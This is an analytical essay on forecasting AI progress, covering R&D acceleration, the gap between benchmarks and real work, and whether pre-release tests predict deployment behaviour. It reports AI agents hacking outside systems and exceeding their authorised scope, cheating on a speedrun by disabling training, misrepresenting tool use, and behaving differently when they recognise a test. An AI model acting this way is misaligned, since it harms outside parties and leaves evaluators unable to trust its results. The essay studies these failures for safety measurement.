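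An earlier disclosure by Anthropic shows why independent access is valuable. In its August risk report, the company said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

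### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

If AI helps build better AI, the improved models can help even more with the next generation. This feedback speeds up progress, but doesn't necessarily make it accelerate without limit. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on this question in a July 2026 METR post, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The equations in the 2025 paper by Whitfill and colleagues are enough to show what the answer depends on.

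Let w be labour's share of the research input. Suppose AI systems do all the research, the supply of their labour grows in proportion to A, and compute is fixed. The formula for algorithmic progress becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(w × p − q)

Better algorithms provide more AI labour, which raises the growth rate through w × p. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which lowers it through q. The loop accelerates by itself only if w × p is greater than q, or equivalently, w × (p/q) is greater than 1. The appendix's estimates for OpenAI give w × (p/q) = 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64. On these numbers, the loop fades unless the company keeps adding compute.

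When compute is growing, as it is now, the loop can permanently raise the rate of progress. Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year and human research staff grow 1.6-fold. Replacing the humans with AI labour that grows in proportion to A would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast in the long run. But more compute also lets a company run more copies of its models. If AI labour instead grows in proportion to A × C, progress would become about 2.4 times as fast. Both calculations use the same estimates of w and p/q, so the result depends heavily on whether extra copies count as extra researchers.

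Neither number is a forecast for Anthropic, where people still direct most of the research. But they show that the pace can double even with a loop that would fade if compute stopped growing. The main model in the 2025 paper implies a weaker loop, because it assumes that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so extra researchers of any kind make no difference. METR's evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic counts against that assumption, but not decisively, because most of it is secret.

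METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Even with no bottlenecks so far, that extrapolation holds only if AI keeps taking over harder parts of research at the recent rate.

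### Pauses and unreleased models

Forecasts and accidents can change what companies do, which is the Lucas critique applied to companies. After several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents hacked outside systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September asking the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR was working at Anthropic at the time. Amodei's call alone is not evidence of a slowdown, because METR's estimate for October still shows rapid progress.

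Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions affect when models appear, but they don't mean that compute or algorithms had stopped producing gains.

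A short pause is nearly invisible on a capability chart. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point, less than half the typical distance between a record score and the trend line. Another company may also set the next record during the pause. If the paused company resumes at its old pace, its trend line moves two weeks to the right and keeps the same slope. Repeated pauses would reduce the slope, because a company that paused for one month in every twelve would progress about 8% more slowly on average.

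A withheld model has a different effect, because the capability exists but outsiders can't measure it. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, each 3.5 points better than the last. If it withholds one, the public sees no new model for six months and then a seven-point jump. A forecaster who fits a curve during the gap might conclude that progress has plateaued, but comparing the public models on either side of the gap gives the correct rate of 14 points a year.

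Growing delays are harder to notice. If the company holds each model back a month longer than the one before, its releases come every four months instead of every three. The public trend falls to 10.5 points a year while internal progress continues at 14. Once the delay stops growing, the public trend returns to 14, which could look like an acceleration.

Companies don't release every model they train, so public models are a selected sample, and the direction of the bias depends on why companies withhold the others. If they withhold models that are too capable to release safely, the best public score understates the best capability achieved. If they withhold disappointing models, the average public model is better than the average model trained, although the best public score may be unaffected. A change in release policy can change which of these biases is present in the data.

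The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a 1.7-fold acceleration at Anthropic, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 mainly because it added newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. The gap between unreleased and public models can be small. dprkay reads the chart as showing two of the unreleased models 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year.

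Adding unreleased models can also bias the trend. If an analyst dates public models by their release but unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest points appear too early compared with the rest and make the trend look steeper. Dating every model by the end of its training, including those never released, would avoid this. Companies could give outside evaluators these dates and the models' scores without revealing how they trained the models. Forecasters could then distinguish a slowdown in research from a delay in release.

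## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents complete tasks assigned by employees, so forecasters can now estimate the transfer gap from data. Agents succeed at real tasks far less often than benchmark-based estimates suggest, but their success rates are rising quickly. It is harder to tell whether these rates are rising as fast as benchmark scores.

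### Success rates inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that members of its research organisation had given coding agents in their normal work. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR times people where it can. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents often needed help. Researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

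The company's November update gives success rates without human intervention, as OpenAI estimates them:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The models METR tests also work without help, so these figures are easier to compare with a time horizon than the September ones. But researchers who can step in at any time have little reason to write complete instructions, so some interventions may only supply details that a benchmark would have included from the start. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its methodology for this comparison. A forecaster who joined the September series to the November one could therefore mistake the effect of the new method for a change in the agents.

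Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes could also skew the measured success rate. If 30 of every 100 tasks have an unclear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the other 70 (about 32 tasks), the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The following rates come from OpenAI's update. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also report some of them. Some categories are broader than others.

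| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

A single time horizon for "AI research" would hide these differences. A company that mostly needs training runs monitored could delegate much of that work now, but one that needs serving code could not.

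### Better agents, or better delegation?

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise from March to October may not be due only to better agents. If 20% of delegated tasks are monitoring and 80% are serving code, agents succeed at about 36% of all tasks at the rates above. If monitoring grows to 60% of the tasks, this covariate shift, described earlier, raises overall success to about 57%, although the agents are no better at either job.

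The September report contains some evidence of such a change. In January, agents mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, researchers were using them more for every kind of work, notably technical help and monitoring, which are among the tasks agents do best. But researchers were also delegating more long and high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by length removes some of that downward effect, but only if the estimated lengths are accurate.

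Changes in the kind of work probably can't explain the whole rise. To add 23 percentage points at constant success rates, about 43% of all tasks would have to move from the worst category in the table to the best. A change within categories is harder to rule out. Researchers may have learned which pieces of serving code an agent can write and kept the rest for themselves.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, weighted by human working time. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's researchers couldn't raise it just by keeping the hard tasks for themselves, because those tasks still count in the total. However, Claude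 supplied some of the ratings, and the share can also rise when people start delegating work that older models could already have done. Forecasters can therefore learn more from it about how widely Anthropic uses AI than about the length of task AI can handle.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates a benchmark horizon for models that METR hasn't measured, using a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. He then compares it with the length of real task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. At OpenAI, he puts that length at 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimate is about nine hours, or 33 times longer.

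Naam's figure for Google is about nine minutes, 41 times shorter than the benchmark-based estimate of roughly six hours. It comes from a chart Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is changing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some components of AI research are becoming automated, but that the end-to-end process is not accelerating significantly.

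Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Argon scores 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software-engineering tasks. Naam finds a similar success rate inside Google, 80%, but for nine-minute tasks. Business Today also describes large projects in which Google uses Argon, such as moving more than 800,000 lines of code to another programming language. These examples don't contradict Naam's estimate, because a company can choose its best cases and people can divide a large project into short tasks.

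The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is uncertain. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so both of his benchmark-based estimates extrapolate beyond that. By his rule of thumb, an error of five ECI points changes the estimate by a factor of two, and Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was six points wide.

The larger problem is that the comparison may mix times for people with different knowledge of the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* bases task lengths on how long a skilled person new to the task would take, whereas an OpenAI researcher usually knows the context. On METR's repository, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, converting them to outsiders' time would reduce the 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold.

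Naam considers this explanation and replies that the difference between specialists and general programmers might be as much as tenfold, too small to explain the whole 33-fold gap. He is right, but a tenfold difference would shrink the gap to only 3.3-fold, or about six months of progress at METR's latest doubling time. OpenAI's September report describes a task's length only as the time a human would take, and that human could be a specialist or a newcomer. If the report means a newcomer, the correction doesn't apply and the gap remains 33-fold.

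An employer may not care about this distinction. If agents can reliably do only what an experienced employee finishes in 16 minutes, the employer can't give them that employee's nine-hour project, however long a newcomer would take. Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason not to read METR's hours as experienced employees' hours. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark overstates ability when benchmark and workplace tasks are both measured by the same kind of worker's time.

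### One set of results, several trends

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. But OpenAI's results can also support a fast trend that starts from a lower level.

With OpenAI's four success rates, a forecaster can do a rough check by drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two results, using the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as typical task lengths. In March, the log-odds of success fall by 0.69 when task length doubles. In October, they fall by only 0.46, so the curve is flatter. The forecaster could accept these two slopes, or assume that the true slope stayed the same and use their average, 0.58.

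| Assumption | Success rate | March horizon | October horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope changed | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Slope changed | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Slope stayed the same | 50% | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| Slope stayed the same | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

For comparison, TechRadar reports that OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, this implies a benchmark doubling time of about 3.7 months. The gap between benchmarks and real work stayed roughly constant if the slope did not change, but if it did, the gap grew by about 40% at the 50% success rate and nearly tripled at 80%.

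The choice can change forecasts of reliable work by years. Suppose an employer wants 80% success on 40-hour tasks. Extending the last row of the table puts that 22 months away, while extending the second row puts it more than 11 years away. Each line rests on only two dates, so these are not serious forecasts, but they show why Naam and someone extending METR's trend can draw such different conclusions from similar data.

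The 80% horizon is especially sensitive to small changes in the results here because both success rates are far below 80%, so the calculation has to extend the curve to much shorter tasks. If agents had done worse on the longer tasks in October, completing 31% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the estimated 80% horizon would double from 16 minutes to 32. The 50% horizon would barely change, from 2.2 hours to 2.4.

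Impossible tasks cause a similar problem. Suppose 10% of the tasks are impossible, perhaps because the researcher left out essential information. An agent that succeeds at 80% of the feasible tasks succeeds at only 72% overall. With October's flatter slope, correcting for this would roughly double the 80% horizon but raise the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% were impossible, an agent would need to complete all the rest to reach 80%. Naam is right to adjust for such tasks, but a small error in the adjustment can greatly change his result.

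Nguyen and Fithian found that predictions on METR's tasks usually improved when every model was given the same slope for how success falls with task length. That is a reason to take the constant-gap calculation seriously, although the pattern may be different for researchers' requests, which are less carefully written than METR's tasks. In real work, failures unrelated to length could flatten the curve even while agents improve at long tasks.

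### The case for using the benchmark trend

Naam acknowledges that exponential growth quickly makes up for a constant gap. A 100-fold gap is a delay of about seven doublings, or roughly two years at METR's latest pace. Someone who relies on the benchmark trend can therefore accept most of his evidence about what AI can do now and still expect it to take on long real tasks soon. The disagreement is mainly about whether the gap stays constant.

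Supporters of the trend can also point to forecasts that were too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40. By March, she thought this was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though she didn't take that exact number literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her underestimate is evidence against discounting the benchmark trend, but it doesn't show that the gains carry over to real work.

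AI models have also completed some very long projects. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes a test in which Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.7 could build a software package that would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The model worked alone for 14 hours and used $251 worth of tokens. Even the low estimate of two weeks, or 80 hours of full-time work, is far longer than Naam's 16 minutes. However, one success doesn't establish a success rate, because an agent that completes only one such project in ten would also sometimes succeed.

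People who use agents every day seem to value them highly. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers are consistent with the low success rates, because an agent that fails more than half the time can still be valuable if people can check its work with little effort.

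Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and an agent completes it 46% of the time. Delegating it saves 83 minutes of work on average, before subtracting the time spent writing the request and checking the result. The researcher comes out about an hour ahead if those steps take 20 minutes, but loses time if they take 90. An employer therefore can't judge how much an agent helps from its success rate alone.

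### Trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

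This result is good evidence about the tools and developers in the trial, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI tasks were harder. The developers' mistaken impressions are also a reason to be cautious about surveys like OpenAI's. The result is much weaker evidence about newcomers, who have more to gain from an assistant that can explain unfamiliar code, or about the much stronger agents of 2026.

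The slowdown may also be consistent with METR's chart. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of about an hour, while the developers took about two hours per task on average. If outsiders would have needed 5 to 18 times as long, those tasks were equivalent to 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. A forecaster would then expect the models to fail at most of them, and developers to spend time on suggestions they couldn't use.

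METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that selection problems had made the results unreliable. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

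The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both intervals included zero. The tasks developers held back probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and doesn't change the rest. The average saving is 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps, the average saving on the remaining tasks is only 17%.

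METR thought AI was likely helping developers more than it had a year earlier. That seems the best reading, though the follow-up is too compromised to show how much more. The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up also doesn't show whether the transfer gap was narrowing, because agents that did better on benchmarks would also be more useful at work if the gap stayed constant.

### Passing tests and getting code accepted

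METR measured one part of the gap more directly by asking four maintainers of three software projects to review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. After allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some changes broke other parts of the software or didn't fully solve the problem, while others were too poorly written to accept.

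This is the concept shift described earlier, and it means that the benchmark overstates how often an agent produces code that a project would accept at first review. The agents had only one attempt and received no feedback, so the study does not measure how often they could eventually produce useful code. A human contributor would usually revise a rejected change, and an agent might be able to fix some of its mistakes the same way.

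On average, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. It also rose more slowly, by nearly 10 points a year, although METR considered this difference only suggestive. The acceptance rate can rise more slowly even if maintainers accept a constant share of the passing code. If they always accept half, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 30% when the benchmark score rises from 40% to 60%.

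A constant ratio would still limit how reliable agents could become. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing changes, the acceptance rate could never exceed 50%, even with a perfect benchmark score. To get past that limit, agents would have to write better code as well as pass more tests.

### When agents cost more than people

An agent can also succeed at real work but cost too much to be worth using. For problems where people can keep spending money to get a better result, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only below that budget.

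METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project whose contributors compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 documented improvements. METR estimated the work involved by interviewing two leading contributors and by asking an AI model. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

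Six AI models then tried to improve a version that people had already highly optimised, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

To illustrate the horizon, suppose an agent quickly improves speed by 1.3% and then runs out of good ideas. At $2,500 per 1%, the same improvement costs people $3,250. On any smaller budget, the agent is ahead once it has made its gain. People overtake it on larger budgets because they keep finding improvements, even if the agent is much cheaper at first.

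The highest result, $3,300, would pay for about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate. Unlike a time horizon, this figure doesn't measure how often agents succeed at tasks of that length. METR estimates that people put about $250,000 worth of work into the whole speedrun, so the agents' contribution was tiny by comparison. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. Some agents tried to cheat, for example by turning off part of the training just before the finish.

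The speedrun has a clear goal and an objective result, so vague instructions can't explain the agents' poor performance. The starting point probably made the task harder, because people had already found most of the easy improvements. METR also tested agents working alone, whereas researchers usually work with them. A person who knows when to use an agent might do better than either would alone, but METR notes that people have sometimes done worse with AI. The Decoder adds that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

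Agents went from no measurable gain to a small one, so they were improving at this work. But this change doesn't measure the gap between benchmark gains and gains on real work, because the expenditure horizon is in dollars and began at zero for some models. To estimate a trend, METR would need clearly positive results for several models working on the same problem from the same starting point.

### A constant, closing or widening gap

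These studies measure different things, and few of them include two comparable dates. The following is how well each fits the three possibilities:

| Evidence | Best fit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's tasks at 50% success | Constant or slowly widening |
| OpenAI's tasks at 80% success | Constant if the slope stayed the same, widening rapidly if it changed |
| Google's tasks | No pattern, because there is only one date |
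| METR's developer trials | Any of the three |
| METR's review of SWE-bench code | A roughly constant ratio, with weak evidence of widening |
| METR's expenditure horizon | No pattern, because the improvement began at zero |

None of this evidence clearly favours a closing gap between benchmark performance and real work, so a forecaster who assumes the gap will close is adding an optimistic assumption about AI progress. At a success rate of about 50%, a constant gap is more defensible because it is compatible with OpenAI's results and requires no change in how benchmarks relate to real work. At an 80% success rate, the uncertainty is so large that a forecaster should report results for both a constant gap and a widening one.

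The gap may also depend on task length. Lee points out that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and that people's goals can change as they work. A ten-minute repair may have one obvious purpose, but a month-long project involves many decisions about what to do next. METR's November results, in which models did poorly on tasks requiring judgment, are consistent with this. If the gap grows with task length, agents could progress from ten-minute to one-hour tasks as forecast but reach month-long projects much later than expected.

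OpenAI could test this by saving a representative sample of tasks from one month and giving the same tasks to later agents in copies of the original working environment. People could judge the results without knowing which agent had produced them. Because the tasks would be the same, changes in what people delegate would not affect the comparison. Repeating the test with short and long tasks would show whether the gap changes with length. Timing both experienced employees and newcomers on some of the tasks would also put OpenAI's hours and METR's on the same scale.

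## Do tests before release predict behaviour across millions of uses?

The success rates in the previous section describe what agents usually do. Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know about failures so rare that most users will never see one, such as giving working instructions for making a poison. To estimate how often these failures will happen, the developer has to extrapolate from a few thousand test queries to the millions or billions that a released model receives.

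Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each time someone uses the model. The chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tests is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. In 100 million uses, it will occur about 100 times. If 10,000 independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be much higher than one in a million. The 95% upper limit would be about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure.

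### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A tester learns more from this than from the usual practice of sending a query once and recording whether the model failed. If a model refuses a query 999 times out of 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, but a single test would almost certainly record a pass.

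Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Among 1,000 test queries, the highest should be near Q(1,000) and the tenth highest near Q(100). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, for the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. This leads to a power law:

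−ln Q(n) = K × n^(−c)

The constants K and c are estimated from the ten highest scores in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides −ln Q by a constant factor.

In an invented example, the tenth-highest probability among 1,000 test queries is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the highest is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast assumes that it keeps shrinking by that factor:

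| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

None of the test queries was likely to cause a failure, but 100,000 queries should include one that causes a failure about once in 60 tries (1.7%). This forecast depends heavily on the top few test results. A line through the same two points would give 0.3% at 100,000 queries if the highest test probability had been three times lower, and 6.1% if it had been three times higher.

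Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 queries and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they projected from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they falsely reassure the developer.

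The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These errors are less alarming than their size suggests, because most of the probabilities were tiny, and in many cases both the predicted and actual risks were probably negligible.

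The main experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct in three quarters of cases. They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application, would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.

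These projections covered at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six, and the ten points that determine the line span only about one. Jones and colleagues think that reaching billions of queries would take "only slightly more extrapolation", which seems optimistic.

Measuring small probabilities also takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number by sampling from an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then correcting for the alteration. If an output has a one-in-a-million chance in the real model and a 1% chance in the altered one, it should appear about 100 times in 10,000 samples. Each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of an output, because the output is 10,000 times less likely in the real model. The total is then 0.01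 in 10,000 samples, or one in a million. This method needs fewer samples to measure the risk of a given query, but testers still have to choose the right queries.

### When users change

The power law assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind. They hope that past queries represent future ones for many risks, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and users may apply it in new settings. A small trial with real users gives a more realistic mix of queries, but it can't include uses that people discover later.

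Attackers also don't choose their queries independently. Someone who finds the query that works once in 60 tries can repeat it 100 times, for an 81% chance of at least one success, and can also post it online. It counts as one query in 100,000 in the forecast, but it could soon make up a much larger share of real use. This is covariate shift, made worse because people are deliberately shifting the mix towards the queries that cause failures.

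### When models recognise tests

Even if the queries stay the same, a model may respond differently when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The elicitation probability measured in the test is then wrong for real use, and running more tests doesn't correct it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave better because someone is testing it, or worse because it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

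Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.01% of tests and 0.95% of real conversations, a 95-fold difference. This is an extreme case, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. Recognition could also create a false trend across releases. If the share of tests recognised rose from 50% to 90% between two such models, measured misbehaviour would fall fivefold without any improvement in real use.

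Estimates of how often models recognise tests depend on the method. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes prompted awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked, from unprompted awareness, when it mentions being tested without being asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured both for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When they asked separate copies of the model to classify its conversations, the copies labelled 99% to 100% of the tests as tests, but also 5% of the real conversations. Obvious features such as exam-style questions seemed to reveal most of the tests. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was undergoing an alignment test in 27% of samples from one group of alignment tests, 1% of samples from another and 0.02% of real conversations.

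Unprompted rates have also varied between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such mentions in 41% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, and in 51% of Astra's samples at the highest setting. However, Forkast reports that Apollo found only 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The two figures for GPT-5.5 suggest that the rate depends heavily on the choice of tests and settings, so these numbers don't establish a steady rise.

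Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often mentioned being tested and there was little time for testing. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo had the same difficulty with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A low rate of such mentions wouldn't show that a model is unaware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that all of them distinguished tests from deployment internally, in at least some layers, whether or not they mentioned it.

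More realistic tests can only partly solve the problem. The UK AISI case study notes that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however well the testers disguised it. In UK AISI's later evaluation, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task, and its reasoning often mentioned the possibility that the environment was fake. UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be simulated, the test exaggerates the danger.

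### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has responded by building tests from real conversations. It published early work in December 2025 and, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), piloted the method before releasing that model in March. Williams and colleagues describe the full procedure. They take conversations between a model already in use and people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next reply, and use another model to label that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then check the forecast against real conversations after the release.

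OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests forecasts from simulated deployment on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. One accurate forecast was that GPT-5.4 would misrepresent its use of tools in 198 of every 100,000 replies, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. The true figure was 207. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher, so 100 million replies would include about 35,200 incidents instead of the predicted 1,700.

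To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the large errors, and the researchers estimate that with a perfect one, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But users had only a few months to change their habits between these models, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work if models' abilities suddenly expanded. Misbehaviour rates also often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although OpenAI's adjustments to the system prompt may explain some of that.

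The simulation did better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. In 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the existing tests 7 times. But the simulation was not clearly more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average by the scoring rule the researchers had chosen in advance.

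Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong in those categories, and nobody knows beforehand which they will be. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. Most of that correlation probably reflects lasting differences between common and rare kinds of misbehaviour. In their published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with actual rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

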